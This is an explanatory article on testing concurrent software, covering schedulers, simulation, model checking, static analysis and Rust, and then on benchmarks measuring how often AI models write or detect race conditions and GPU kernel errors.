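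Large Java programs had much the same problem until recently. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fray*, describe a tool that can run existing Java tests under PCT and similar schedulers without changes to the code. They tried it on 2,664 tests from three mature open-source projects, Kafka, Lucene and Guava, all of which normally pass. Under some schedule 371 of them failed, and the failures led back to 18 distinct bugs, of which the developers have confirmed 16. (Many of the failing tests matter less than that number suggests. In Guava, about 70% of them depended on timeouts, and some of those could fail only if a timeout expired at a very improbable moment.)

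One of the Kafka bugs was about four years old, and the project already had tests that could trigger it. A function that closes a data stream checks whether the stream is already closed, marks it "pending" and then marks it "done". As in the bank transfer, these steps are protected only individually, so another thread can run between them. When two threads close the same stream, one can pass the check and then be paused while the other closes the stream completely. The first thread then tries to change the stream from "done" back to "pending".

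Fray switches threads only at synchronisation operations, so in its normal mode it would never expose a wrong total in the unlocked counter, however many times it ran the code. Li and colleagues expect developers to remove data races with a race detector first. Fray also can't interleave tasks that share a thread, which is why it missed a bug in a Kotlin library. For the same reason, a tool that controls only threads would not help with the JavaScript deposit function.

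*Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) makes these schedulers available for kernel code, where people have rarely used them. *REINS* (2026) uses an AI agent to choose the schedule.

### Simulating the machines as well

For programs that span several machines, *deterministic simulation testing* runs the whole system in one process, where a single thread simulates each machine in turn.

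Suppose the counter sits on a server, and machines A and B each request its value and send back a value one higher. The simulator keeps undelivered messages in a pool. At each step it delivers one at random and adds any reply to the pool, much as *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) describes. It may also lose a message or crash a machine. The server receives two reads and two writes, and 4 of their 6 possible orders lose an increment. All the random choices follow from one starting number, the *seed*, so rerunning a failing seed repeats the failure exactly.

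A test that simulates time can run through an hour's delay as quickly as a microsecond's. Such a test could have reproduced the delay behind the DynamoDB outage, but only if somebody had thought to allow for delays that long.

Amazon uses the method for Aurora DSQL, a database that spans several regions. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), the developers concentrate on simulating errors and failures, because most bugs in complex distributed systems are in the code that handles errors. To use the method, they had to make all of the code deterministic, including thread scheduling, and build a simulated network that can lose, delay and reorder messages. They also inject faults into the deployed system under load, to confirm that it handles failures as well as it did in simulation.

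### Exploring every state

Different schedules often reach the same *state*, which for the counter consists of each thread's position, the contents of its register and the value in memory. A *model checker* starts from the initial state, finds every state that one more step could lead to, skips those it has already seen to avoid repeating work, and continues until it finds no new ones.

The counter program has 21 states if we ignore the registers of finished threads. Two are end states, one with the counter at 2 and one with it at 1, and the checker reports a sequence of steps that ends with the counter at 1. If a search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds on every schedule of that program with that input, which no number of test runs can establish.

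Twenty-one states are no saving over 20 schedules, but larger programs can have far fewer states than schedules. The two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 schedules and only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, though different data values multiply that number. Adding threads also multiplies the number of states, and ten such threads have about 26 billion combinations of positions. This growth is called the *state explosion* problem. People usually set bounds on the check, for instance three threads or five passes through each loop, and a clean result then covers nothing beyond those bounds.

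*Partial-order reduction* cuts the number of schedules to try without missing any outcome. Two neighbouring steps are independent if swapping them makes no difference. Thread A's increment is independent of everything thread B does, because it touches only A's register, and the two loads are independent of each other. The order of one thread's load and the other's store can matter, as can the order of the two stores. Schedules that differ only in the order of independent steps belong to the same group, so the counter's 20 schedules fall into four groups, and trying one from each is enough. CHESS achieves a similar reduction by remembering which happens-before orders it has already explored.

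Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java, runs the program in its own interpreter instead of the normal Java system. This gives it full control over execution, but someone has to write a substitute by hand for each library function that is not written in Java. Li and colleagues tried it on the same 2,664 tests as Fray, and it could not run any of them. On small benchmark programs that it could run, it was typically 31.5 times slower than normal execution, compared with 3.2 times for Fray. They used its random search rather than its exhaustive one, but both need the same interpreter.

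Tools that only interleave steps miss the effects of store buffering. Some model checkers, including Nidhugg and GenMC, account for the memory model. They can explore every execution of a program without loops, as *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025) explains. People also model-check designs before any code exists, using languages such as TLA+.

### Comparing results with a sequential order

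Controlling the schedule is of little use without a way to tell whether the outcome was right. For shared data structures, a widely used criterion is *linearizability*, which requires that each call could have taken effect at a single moment between its start and its return. The results must then match those of the same calls made one at a time, in an order where any call that finished before another began still comes first.

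A checker records when each call started and ended and what it returned, then searches for a one-at-a-time order of the calls that fits those times and results. If two overlapping calls each increment a counter that starts at 0 and return its new value, one should return 1 and the other 2. If both return 1, no order fits and the checker reports an error. It also reports an error if one call returns 2 and another, which started after the first had finished, returns 1.

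The specification is easy to write, because an ordinary single-threaded counter gives the results each order should produce. The search can take a lot of computation, since ten overlapping calls have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, though good checkers rule out most of them early.

Lincheck applies this to Java data structures. It generates the calls, controls their schedule and checks the results, and its developers reported finding nine new bugs with it. Fray found eight of the nine, but only after Li and colleagues wrote out the calls and the acceptable results by hand. Jepsen tests distributed databases. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes it as a framework for finding consistency violations while machines or networks fail.

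A clean result covers only the recorded histories. It also doesn't cover operations that a program builds from several calls. For example, even if a counter's "get" and "set" operations are each linearizable, two threads that each get the value, add 1 and set it can still lose an increment.

### Checking the source code

A *static analyser* examines the source without running it. For the counter, it can work out which locks a thread is certain to hold at each access, and warn if accesses from different threads have no lock in common. An analyser that warns whenever it cannot rule out an error covers all schedules and inputs, including code that no test reaches.

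The drawback of static analysis is false alarms. If the main thread waits for both counter threads to finish and then prints the total without taking the lock, the read is safe, but a simple analysis of locks will still warn about it. More precise analysis removes some of these alarms. However, exact static race detection is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program, so any analyser must warn about some safe code or miss some real races. The compiler built by Paznikov and colleagues avoids false alarms by using static analysis only to find accesses that are certainly safe. If it can't prove that an access is safe, it keeps a call that may be unnecessary instead of issuing a warning.

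The programming language Rust builds a check of this kind into its type system. While one part of a program can change a value, the compiler allows no other part to access it, unless the value has a type designed for sharing. Code in which two threads change a plain counter does not compile. The programmer has to put the counter inside a lock, for example, and the code can then reach it only by taking the lock. Safe Rust, which excludes blocks marked `unsafe`, therefore has no data races on any schedule or input. In an `unsafe` block, the programmer takes over responsibility for some of the rules, and the guarantee assumes that any such blocks in the program and its libraries are correct.

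Other race conditions get through. This code compiles and loses increments:

```
let old = *counter.lock().unwrap();   // lock, read, unlock
*counter.lock().unwrap() = old + 1;   // lock, write, unlock
```

If Rust code reads a counter under a lock on one line and writes the new value under the same lock on the next, another thread can take the lock in between. Combining the lines into `*counter.lock().unwrap() = *counter.lock().unwrap() + 1` is worse, because Rust holds the first lock until the end of the statement, so the thread waits for a lock it already holds. The compiler accepts both versions, and it also accepts two threads that take two locks in opposite orders. *XRust* (2026) presents a tool, based on a modified ThreadSanitizer, for finding the remaining "logical races" in Linux drivers written in Rust.

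### Proof

*Deductive proof* uses logic to show that a program meets its specification, without running it or listing its states. For the locked counter, a proof could use the invariant that whenever no thread holds the lock, the counter equals the number of completed increments. This is true at the start, and each locked increment keeps it true, so it holds on every schedule and for any number of threads, as long as the counter does not overflow. Separation logic, which tracks which thread may access which memory, makes such proofs manageable for larger programs, and a proof checker can verify every step. A proof can still miss errors if the specification leaves something out or if the proof assumes something false about the compiler or the hardware.

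The methods compare as follows. Where the table mentions assertions, crashes and deadlocks count as errors even if nobody has written any.

| Method | Schedules a clean result covers | Needs a specification? | Typical misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race detection | The observed run, and some reorderings of it | No | Code that did not run; errors without a data race | 5–15 times slower, 5–10 times the memory |
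| Systematic scheduling | All schedules of one test up to a preemption bound, if the search finishes | Assertions in the test | Other inputs; bugs that need more preemptions | Often thousands of runs per test |
| PCT | A random sample, with a minimum chance of finding each bug | Assertions in the test | Deep bugs in long runs; other inputs | 2–3 times slower, over many runs |
| Deterministic simulation | The message orders and faults that the tried seeds produce | Assertions about the whole system | Faults and delays that the simulator leaves out | Deterministic code and a simulator |
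| Model checking | All schedules within the bounds | Properties to check | Anything beyond the bounds or missing from the model | Time and memory that can grow exponentially |
| Linearizability checking | The recorded histories | A single-threaded version | Errors that span several calls | A search that can grow factorially |
| Static analysis | All, if the analyser warns whenever in doubt | Not for data races | Race conditions without a data race | People's time spent on false alarms |
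| Rust's type system | All, for data races in safe code | No | Deadlocks; other race conditions; faulty `unsafe` code | Writing or rewriting the program in Rust |
| Deductive proof | All | Yes, a full one | Errors in the specification or the assumptions | Usually the most expert work |

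## How often is the concurrent code that models write wrong?

Most benchmarks for AI-written code run each program on a few tests, which would count many faulty concurrent programs as correct. The most careful measurement so far uses a model checker instead. The best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote programs that passed on the first try for 89 of 115 small problems (77%). Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and small exercises are easier than real software. There is much less evidence about the code that people ship.

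### 115 exercises and a model checker

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 problems. Forty-three came from *Java Concurrency in Practice*, a standard textbook. One of these asks for an object that holds a whole number and lets several threads increment it safely, much like the two-thread counter. Google's Gemini wrote three variations of each textbook problem, and the researchers kept the 72 that still called for the same concurrent behaviour.

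Each prompt asked for a complete Java program in one file, without outside libraries and with only a few threads and loop iterations, to limit the number of states the model checker had to explore. The researchers ran the model checker, Java PathFinder, on every program that compiled. It looked for data races, deadlocks, threads that never get a turn, and unhandled exceptions (run-time errors). A program passed only if PathFinder reported no errors.

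Huang and colleagues limited PathFinder's search to ten times the depth that their own solution to the problem required, and to nine seconds in their published configuration. A pass therefore means that PathFinder found no error within those limits, which is still far stronger evidence than a passing test.

The table gives results for six of the 23 models. The last four columns count errors on the first try.

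| Model | Passed on first try | Passed within three tries | Data races | Deadlocks | Unhandled exceptions | PathFinder broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 (77%) | 105 (91%) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 (68%) | 91 (79%) | 7 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 (66%) | 85 (74%) | 5 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 69 (60%) | 95 (83%) | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 (50%) | 71 (62%) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
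| Mistral 7B | 3 (3%) | 14 (12%) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Across all 23 models, 829 of 2,645 first tries passed. About two thirds of the failures did not compile, usually because of a syntax error or a missing import. A model that rarely produces a working program has few chances to produce a race, which is why Mistral 7B has only one race. The models therefore can't be ranked by their number of races.

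The strongest models almost always wrote code that compiled, so their failures are better evidence of how they handle concurrency. PathFinder reported between 8 and 12 races and deadlocks for each of the top four models, or 7% to 10% of the problems. GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o had eight each, although GPT-5 passed 20 more problems, partly because only 2 of its programs failed to compile, compared with 11 of GPT-4o's.

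These error counts are rough, because they don't always match the pass rates. Opus 4.1's errors add up to its 37 failures, but the errors listed for GPT-5 account for at most 22 of its 26 failures, and those for GPT-4o at most 30 of 46, so either model may have had more races than the table shows. Zephyr 7B, a small model, supposedly had 123 compilation errors on 115 problems. The pass counts are more trustworthy, and they add up to the 829 passes that Huang and colleagues report.

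Some programs failed because they ran on a single thread. For example, one model built a vehicle tracker around a thread-safe table, but the main function only filled in two starting positions and stopped. Huang and colleagues looked at 23 such programs and judged that 19 had a design meant for several threads. (Their model-by-model counts add up to 41 such programs.) Someone who wanted a thread-safe class to use elsewhere might have been happy with the tracker, but the benchmark has good reason to fail it, because PathFinder can't find a race in a program that starts only one thread.

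The deadlock counts may also include a milder bug, in which a program finishes its work but never exits because it didn't shut down its pool of worker threads. In the one deadlock report that Huang and colleagues print, two worker threads are waiting for new tasks from an empty queue, which is what happens in such a program. They are not waiting for each other's locks.

### How far to trust the scores

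PathFinder passed some wrong programs. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 115 of the 829 programs that passed and judged 106 correct. Of the other nine, four handed the wrong values to their threads, two ended threads improperly, two never made the threads interact and one had incomplete classes. In one program, two threads were supposed to share an object that records a server's status, but each thread created its own, so there was no race.

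Nine wrong programs out of 115 is about 8%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from 4% to 14%. If 8% of GPT-5's passes are also wrong, it solved about 82 problems (71%) on the first try, not 89 problems. None of the nine errors was a race that PathFinder had missed, though people reading code can miss races too.

Here, PathFinder is most likely to miss a race condition that involves no data race. The bank transfer that protects each step separately would pass, because the benchmark adds no *assertions*, which are lines that check conditions such as a balance not being negative. The vehicle tracker's update function has the same weakness. It checks whether a vehicle is in the table and then stores the new position as a separate step. This is harmless because nothing in the program removes vehicles. If somebody added a function that removes them, an update could put a vehicle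 back just after another thread had removed it, and PathFinder would report no data race.

PathFinder may also have failed some correct programs. In 15 of Opus 4.1's 37 failures, PathFinder itself broke down, for example because it ran out of memory or did not support something in the program. Huang and colleagues count these as failures because PathFinder finishes on their reference solutions. But a correct program can use a library feature that the reference solution doesn't, and PathFinder's support for Java's libraries is patchy, as Li and colleagues found when they compared it with Fray. If the programs on which PathFinder broke down are left out, Opus 4.1 passed 78 of 100 and GPT-5 passed 89 of 111, which would cut GPT-5's lead from ten percentage points to two.

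The 115 problems are also not independent of each other. The 72 variations come from only 24 of the original problems, so 96 of the 115 are versions of those 24. A model that can't solve one version will probably struggle with the others. Even if all 115 were independent, GPT-5's score would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

The problems are also short and come from a book published in 2006, which the models may well have seen in training. The book mostly gives fragments rather than complete programs, and it doesn't include the variations, so memory alone would not have been enough. Still, solving 77% of textbook exercises is not a reliable estimate of how much concurrent code a model would get right in a large system, where the lock that a function needs may be defined in another file and the code that fails to take it may be in a third.

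Gupta's similarly named thesis, *ConcurBench* (2025), comes closer to that situation. It takes concurrent functions from popular open-source projects and has models write them again, given varying amounts of the surrounding code. Models did substantially better when given the whole file than when given only the function's name and inputs. But Gupta checks the results with tests, so some passing functions may contain races.

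Neither benchmark sets the same problem with and without concurrency, so neither shows how much of the difficulty comes from concurrency. An older benchmark does make this comparison. The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* reports that StarCoder2-15B solved 61.6% of problems when writing ordinary code and 23.1% when writing parallel code. CodeLlama-13B dropped from 52.8% to 17.4%. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and part of the drop may come from unfamiliar parallel programming tools rather than from races.

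Results for newer models on the PathFinder benchmark would be more useful. Huang and colleagues plan to add them to a public leaderboard, but a March 2026 copy of the *CONCUR* leaderboard listed no models. The published scores also lack a human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 115 problems a professional programmer would get right on the first try.

### What three tries are worth

GPT-5's second score, 105 of 115, is a *pass@k* score, the share of problems for which at least one of k tries passes. If each try at a problem passes independently with probability q, at least one of k tries passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q were 0.77 for every problem, a model would solve 99% of them in three tries.

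GPT-5 solved 91%, because q varies from problem to problem. A model may get most problems right nearly every time and a few wrong nearly every time, and extra tries don't help much with those few. This is clearer with Gemini 3 Pro, which solved only 74% in three tries when the formula predicts 96%, so it seems to have failed repeatedly on the same problems. GPT-4o gained much more from extra tries, going from 69 problems to 95 and overtaking both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.1.

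Extra tries help a developer only if there is some way to tell which program is right. If GPT-5 writes three programs for each problem and the developer picks one at random, the expected success rate is 77%, the same as for a single try. To get 91%, the developer needs an oracle that can pick out a correct program whenever there is one. PathFinder is the oracle in the benchmark, but most development teams rely on ordinary tests.

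Suppose two of three programs increment a counter without a lock and the third uses one. All three will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, so the test gives a developer no reason to choose the third. A developer who prefers the fastest program may even choose a wrong one, because locking takes time. With ordinary code, the same test would usually reject the wrong programs, so the extra tries would help.

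More tries also give a faulty checker more chances to accept a wrong program. If a model always gets a problem wrong and the checker mistakenly passes one wrong program in ten, a developer who tries once will accept a wrong program 10% of the time. A developer who keeps trying until something passes, up to three times, will accept one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A coding agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass does much the same thing, often with many more than three tries.

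Comparing a program with a known correct solution is no substitute for running it. Some benchmarks use CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two programs resemble each other. This score can miss concurrency errors because, for example, removing a lock changes very little of a program's text. Huang and colleagues calculated CodeBLEU for all the models. Zephyr 7B scored 0.53 and GPT-4o 0.55, although Zephyr solved 4 problems on the first try and GPT-4o solved 69.

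### GPU kernels

Models also write a lot of code for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. A *kernel*, which here has nothing to do with the Linux kernel, is a function that all these threads run, each on its own part of the data. Threads often pass each other partial results through shared memory, and they use barriers to wait until the data is ready. (These barriers make threads wait for one another, unlike the memory barriers that make a processor empty its queue of writes.)

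A new kernel usually has to do the same calculation as an existing one, only faster, so a tester can run both on the same input and compare the results. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels, draws five random inputs of one fixed size. In its common setting, it accepts a result x if |x − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|, where y is the result from the trusted version. If y is 1, any x from 0.98 to 1.02 passes. The check needs some tolerance because a correct kernel may add numbers in a different order and round differently.

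In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, and all nine passed a check of this kind. A stricter check, which varied the input sizes and compared the results with a more precise calculation, caught all nine and passed 15 correct kernels. One of the faulty kernels gave wrong answers on rows of 3 numbers but not on rows of 256. The experiment shows that the usual check can miss such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often models make them, because Sarkar planted them.

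Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, estimate how often such code is wrong. They examined 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public collection of training data for a kernel-writing model. The system behind the collection had apparently accepted all of them. The data doesn't record acceptance directly, so the researchers inferred it from a recorded speed measurement, which suggests that a kernel had passed the system's checks and been timed. They ran ten further tests on each kernel, for example with very large and very small numbers, new input sizes and lower-precision arithmetic.

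| Result | Kernels | Share of 2,638 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one test | 1,639 | 62.1% |
| The same, without the test for infinities and NaNs | 1,132 | 42.9% |
| Broken whatever tolerance one allows | 1,043 | 39.5% |
| The same, without the test for infinities and NaNs | 229 | 8.7% |

NaN stands for "not a number", the result of a calculation with no answer, such as 0/0. The test puts NaNs and infinities into the input and checks that they come out in the same places as in the original. In 868 kernels, an ordinary number came out instead. Shah and Shrestha argue that this matters because a NaN shows that something has gone wrong during training, and a kernel that replaces it hides the problem. I think they are right about kernels presented as exact replacements. But many of these kernels may work correctly on every input they will ever receive, so 39.5% is a poor estimate of how many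 give wrong answers in normal use.

The researchers also traced 31 kernels that the usual check accepted and theirs rejected. They judged 16 plainly broken and 8 wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and they excluded the other 7 as outside the audit's scope. The 62.1% probably includes some cases of the last two kinds.

None of these rates measures concurrency errors. The closest measure is a test that runs each kernel five times on the same input and compares the results byte for byte. The results differed for 126 kernels, or 4.9% of those on which the test could run. These 126 are more than half of the 229 kernels in the last row of the table. Most of the others did not run at all, and 25 reused the memory that holds their results, so a second call could overwrite the answer from the first.

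The 4.9% could be too high an estimate of how many kernels contain races, because adding numbers in a varying order can change the rounding even when the synchronisation is correct. (Some users need identical results every time and would still call this a fault.) It could also be too low, because five runs can easily miss a rare race. For instance, if a race changes the result in one run out of a hundred, five runs will reveal it only about 5% of the time.

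A second collection has 213 kernels written by a system from the company Sakana AI, and only 4 of them (1.9%) gave different results between runs. Both rates depend on the models and methods that produced the kernels, so we can't infer from either how a current model would do.

The usual check is poor at catching any of these faults. Shah and Shrestha applied KernelBench's test to the 2,638 kernels, and it accepted 2,472, of which their own tests rejected 1,487. With a much stricter tolerance, KernelBench's test still accepted 1,263 kernels that their tests rejected. Tightening the tolerance does little to catch races, because a kernel with a race can give exactly the right answer when its threads happen to run in a harmless order. *KernelAudit* (2026) examines six programs for verifying AI-written kernels and also finds that comparing outputs misses some violations.

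Tests can miss a race like the one in a kernel from FlashMLA, a widely used GPU library. Pairs of threads exchange numbers through a shared buffer. Each thread writes its own number, waits at a barrier, and then reads its partner's. After the last exchange, the threads reuse the buffer for other numbers, but nothing makes them wait for their partners to finish reading. A fast thread can therefore overwrite a number that its slower partner has not yet read.

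The kernel passed all 1,534 of its test cases. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) then added a short delay before the last read, and 637 of the cases failed. With one more barrier, all 1,534 passed despite the delay. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Wu and colleagues checked 189 kernel set-ups from 12 libraries and compilers, using a tool that covers all schedules of a kernel for a fixed input size. The tool verified 105 and flagged 64, including 18 for potential races and 8 for barriers that may not work as intended. Some flagged kernels never go wrong in practice. For example, one kernel in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library lacked a necessary wait, but the current compiler happens to add it, so the kernel is safe unless a later version of the compiler stops doing so.

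The kernels in this set came from experts, compilers and AI agents, and the results are not broken down by source. They suggest that kernels in established libraries often have synchronisation problems too. Vu and Tan (2026) report a much lower rate in *Racer*. They checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 4 of which were data races. NVIDIA's own checking tool reported none of these races.

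The two rates, roughly one in ten and one in six hundred, differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Wu and colleagues mostly chose kernels with complicated synchronisation and counted potential races. Vu and Tan counted confirmed or reported bugs in kernels of all kinds, and their tool could not process a fifth of those kernels. Neither rate can serve as a human baseline for the 4.9% of AI-written kernels whose results varied. Some researchers now prove that individual AI-written kernels are free of races, as in *LARK* (2026).

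### Code in real projects

Coding agents now contribute to thousands of open-source projects through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. No published study appears to have counted the concurrency errors in agents' pull requests and compared them with those in similar human ones. The nearest evidence either covers bugs in general or comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results.

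Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but it may not apply to concurrency errors. The agents mostly handled repetitive, well-defined tasks, where such errors are probably rare whoever does the work.

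The comparison also left little time for anyone to find rare races. Researchers normally identify the change that introduced a bug by tracing back from a later fix, so a bug counts only once somebody has found it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025. About two thirds of the agents' pull requests in their data came from OpenAI's Codex, which came out in May 2025, so those changes were at most six months old. The Linux concurrency bugs that Gong and colleagues could date lasted more than three years on average before anybody fixed them. Most likely, nobody would have noticed a race that an agent introduced in the summer of 2025 by the time data collection ended.

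*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that the most frequently reported bugs are functional errors, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability problems. It has a similar limitation, because it can only include bugs that earlier researchers could detect, and anyone who judges code by running ordinary tests will seldom report a race.

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compares 320 open-source pull requests written with AI to 150 written by people alone. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, problems with the order of operations, missing dependencies and misuse of concurrency were nearly twice as common in the AI group.

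CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, so it benefits if people worry about AI-written code. It sorted the problems into its own categories, and a problem that a reviewer flags may not be a bug that could cause a failure. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that a CodeRabbit author admitted it was hard to confirm who had written each pull request. CodeRabbit also counted problems per pull request rather than per line of code, so if the AI-written changes were longer, they would have had more problems for that reason alone.

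Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that AI is especially bad at concurrency. ITPro reports an average of 10.83 problems per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio was slightly higher, at nearly 2, in the category that includes concurrency, but that category also includes missing dependencies, which have nothing to do with threads.

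## How well do models spot races by reading code?

A language model can also look for races by reading the source code without running it. This method doesn't depend on how threads happen to be scheduled during a test, and it works on unfinished functions that a race detector couldn't run. But a model can overlook a race or report one that doesn't exist. On the most demanding benchmark so far, which requires identifying the variable and lines involved, the best of 15 models scored about 75% and most scored below 60%. Models do better when they only have to detect whether a program has a race, and they become unreliable when the answer depends on the processor's memory model.

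### Precision, recall and F1

*Recall* is the share of the real races that a reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real races.

Suppose 10 of a project's 1,000 functions contain a race, and a reviewer flags 9 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 sound functions. Recall is 90%, and the reviewer also judges 90% of the sound functions correctly. But only 9 of the 108 reports are right, so precision is about 8%. Precision is low because sound functions outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces far more false reports than there are races.

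F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). It stays close to the lower of the two, and here it is 15%. If half the functions contained a race, the same reviewer would flag 450 of the 500 with a race and 50 of the 500 without one, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 90%. An F1 score therefore depends on how common races are in the benchmark as well as on the reviewer's skill.

Races are rare in real code. *DR.FIX* (2025) reports that Uber's race detection found over 8,000 in three years. In a code base of about 46 million lines, that is roughly one per 6,000 lines, so an estimate that one function in a hundred contains a race is probably too high, even allowing for races the detector missed.

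(*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even easier to misread. Somebody who never reported a race would be 99% accurate on the 1,000 functions.)

*Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (Jain and Purandare, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4, on 34 small C programs, 8 of which had a data race. GPT-4o reported a race in all 34, for a recall of 100%, a precision of 24% and an F1 of 38%. GPT-4 reported races in 14 programs and was right about 7 of them, for a recall of 88% and a precision of 50%. If GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rates on programs of which 1 in 100 had a race, only about 3% of its reports would be right.

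### Finding the variable and the line

*DRPBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 1,003 programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. It contains 549 hand-labelled data races, each recorded with the variable and lines involved. A model has to predict these races from the source code alone. The labels record whether a race is possible, so the score doesn't depend on the thread schedule of a particular run.

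Gemini 3, given extra time to reason before answering, did best, with an F1 of 74.89%. Most of the 15 models scored under 60%, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.80%. F1 combines missed races and false reports into one score, so an F1 of about 75% could mean finding roughly 411 of the 549 races with about 140 false reports, or finding every race with two in five reports false.

The researchers single out two kinds of failure. One is distraction by a shared variable that appears many times. Here is an illustration, in simplified C:

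```
void worker() {              // several threads run this
  lock(&m);
  hits = hits + 1;
  if (hits > limit) hits = limit;
  unlock(&m);
  report(hits);              // reads hits without the lock
  lock(&m);
  hits = hits - 1;
  unlock(&m);
}
```

The name `hits` appears seven times, six of them under the lock. The seventh, in the call to `report`, reads `hits` without the lock and can race with another thread's write. A model whose answer is "the lock protects `hits`" is right about most of the function but misses the race. A model also misses it if it reports a race on `hits` but identifies the wrong lines.

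The other kind of failure is misreading synchronisation that doesn't use the standard library's locks:

```
atomic_int busy = 0;
int total = 0;

void add(int n) {            // several threads run this
  while (atomic_exchange(&busy, 1)) { }
  total = total + n;
  busy = 0;
}
```

The call to `atomic_exchange` writes 1 to `busy` and returns the old value in one indivisible step. A thread that gets 0 may go ahead, and every other thread loops until that thread sets `busy` back to 0. This is a hand-written lock, so `total` is safe. A model that looks for familiar lock calls finds none and wrongly reports a race.

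It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real race. If the loop were `while (busy) { }` followed by `busy = 1;`, the code would still look like a lock, but two threads could both read `busy` as 0 before either set it to 1, and then both change `total` at once.

Conventional tools have trouble with unusual code too. Holter, Saan and colleagues searched real C programs for coding idioms that prevent tools from proving that a program has no data races, then turned them into small test programs and contributed them to SV-COMP. A cautious static analyser can at least report "unknown" rather than a wrong result. According to *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026), one common type of analyser usually does so when a race exists, because it considers more behaviours than the program really has and so can't confirm that a suspected race is possible.

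### Models against race detectors

A comparison presented at the Internetware conference in July 2026 found more favourable results. It used more than 3,950 files of concurrent code, with over 1.4 million lines, from standard benchmarks, Linux kernel verification tasks and large real projects. The researchers tested language models of various sizes with a direct question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and as an agent that worked through several stages. They compared the best set-up with ThreadSanitizer and with static tools such as SVF and OpenRace. The agent had the highest F1. Its precision was significantly higher than that of the conventional tools, its recall was similar, and it didn't need to compile or run the code.

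This is compatible with the low scores on *DRPBench*, partly because a "hit" can mean different things. Suppose each of 100 programs has one race, and a model flags all 100 but identifies the right variable and lines in only 60. If only detection counts, its F1 is 100%. If the location must also be right, each of the other 40 answers counts as both a false report and a missed race, and F1 falls to 60%. This gap between detecting and locating races has existed since the first experiments. *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that models such as GPT-4 were usable for yes-or-no answers but worse than conventional tools at identifying the variables.

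*DRPBench* measures models against a complete list of races, while the Internetware comparison measures them against other tools, which also miss races or raise false alarms. A model with an F1 of 60% beats a tool with 50% but still makes many mistakes. The two collections also contain different programs, and a different share of programs with races would change F1 even if the models' abilities stayed the same.

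F1 also does not measure how much work a report creates. ThreadSanitizer identifies two memory accesses from an actual run, while a model produces an argument that somebody has to check.

Combining models and tools might help, because the Internetware researchers found that models and tools raise false alarms on different patterns of code. If a second reviewer checked the same 1,000 functions, with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes, both would flag on average about 8 of the 10 faulty functions and about 10 of the 990 sound ones. Counting only the functions that both flagged would raise precision from 8% to 45% and lower recall from 90% to 81%. Real mistakes overlap more than this, so the gain would be smaller, and a team that must not miss a race would also want to check the functions that only one reviewer flagged.

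### Questions about memory models

The tests so far only required models to consider schedules, but on real processors a write can also become visible late or out of order, as in the store-buffering example. A later version of Jain and Purandare's study, *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, presented in March 2026, tested newer models on both kinds of question. GPT-5 was best at finding concurrency bugs under sequential consistency, where every result comes from some interleaving, and OpenAI's o1 came second. Under relaxed memory models, where other results are possible, o1 did best, but no LLM was reliable.

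The questions about relaxed memory used 25 *litmus tests*. As *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) explains, a litmus test is a small program that probes a memory model by asking whether it can reach a particular final state. The 2025 version of Jain and Purandare's study prints this one, which specialists call 2+2W:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| x = 2 | y = 3 |
| y = 1 | x = 4 |

Can the program end with x = 2 and y = 3? Each access is atomic, so there is no data race, but nothing in the program requires the processor or compiler to keep the writes in order.

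No interleaving gives this result. For x to end as 2, thread 1's write to x must come after thread 2's. Thread 1 writes y after that, so y ends as 1.

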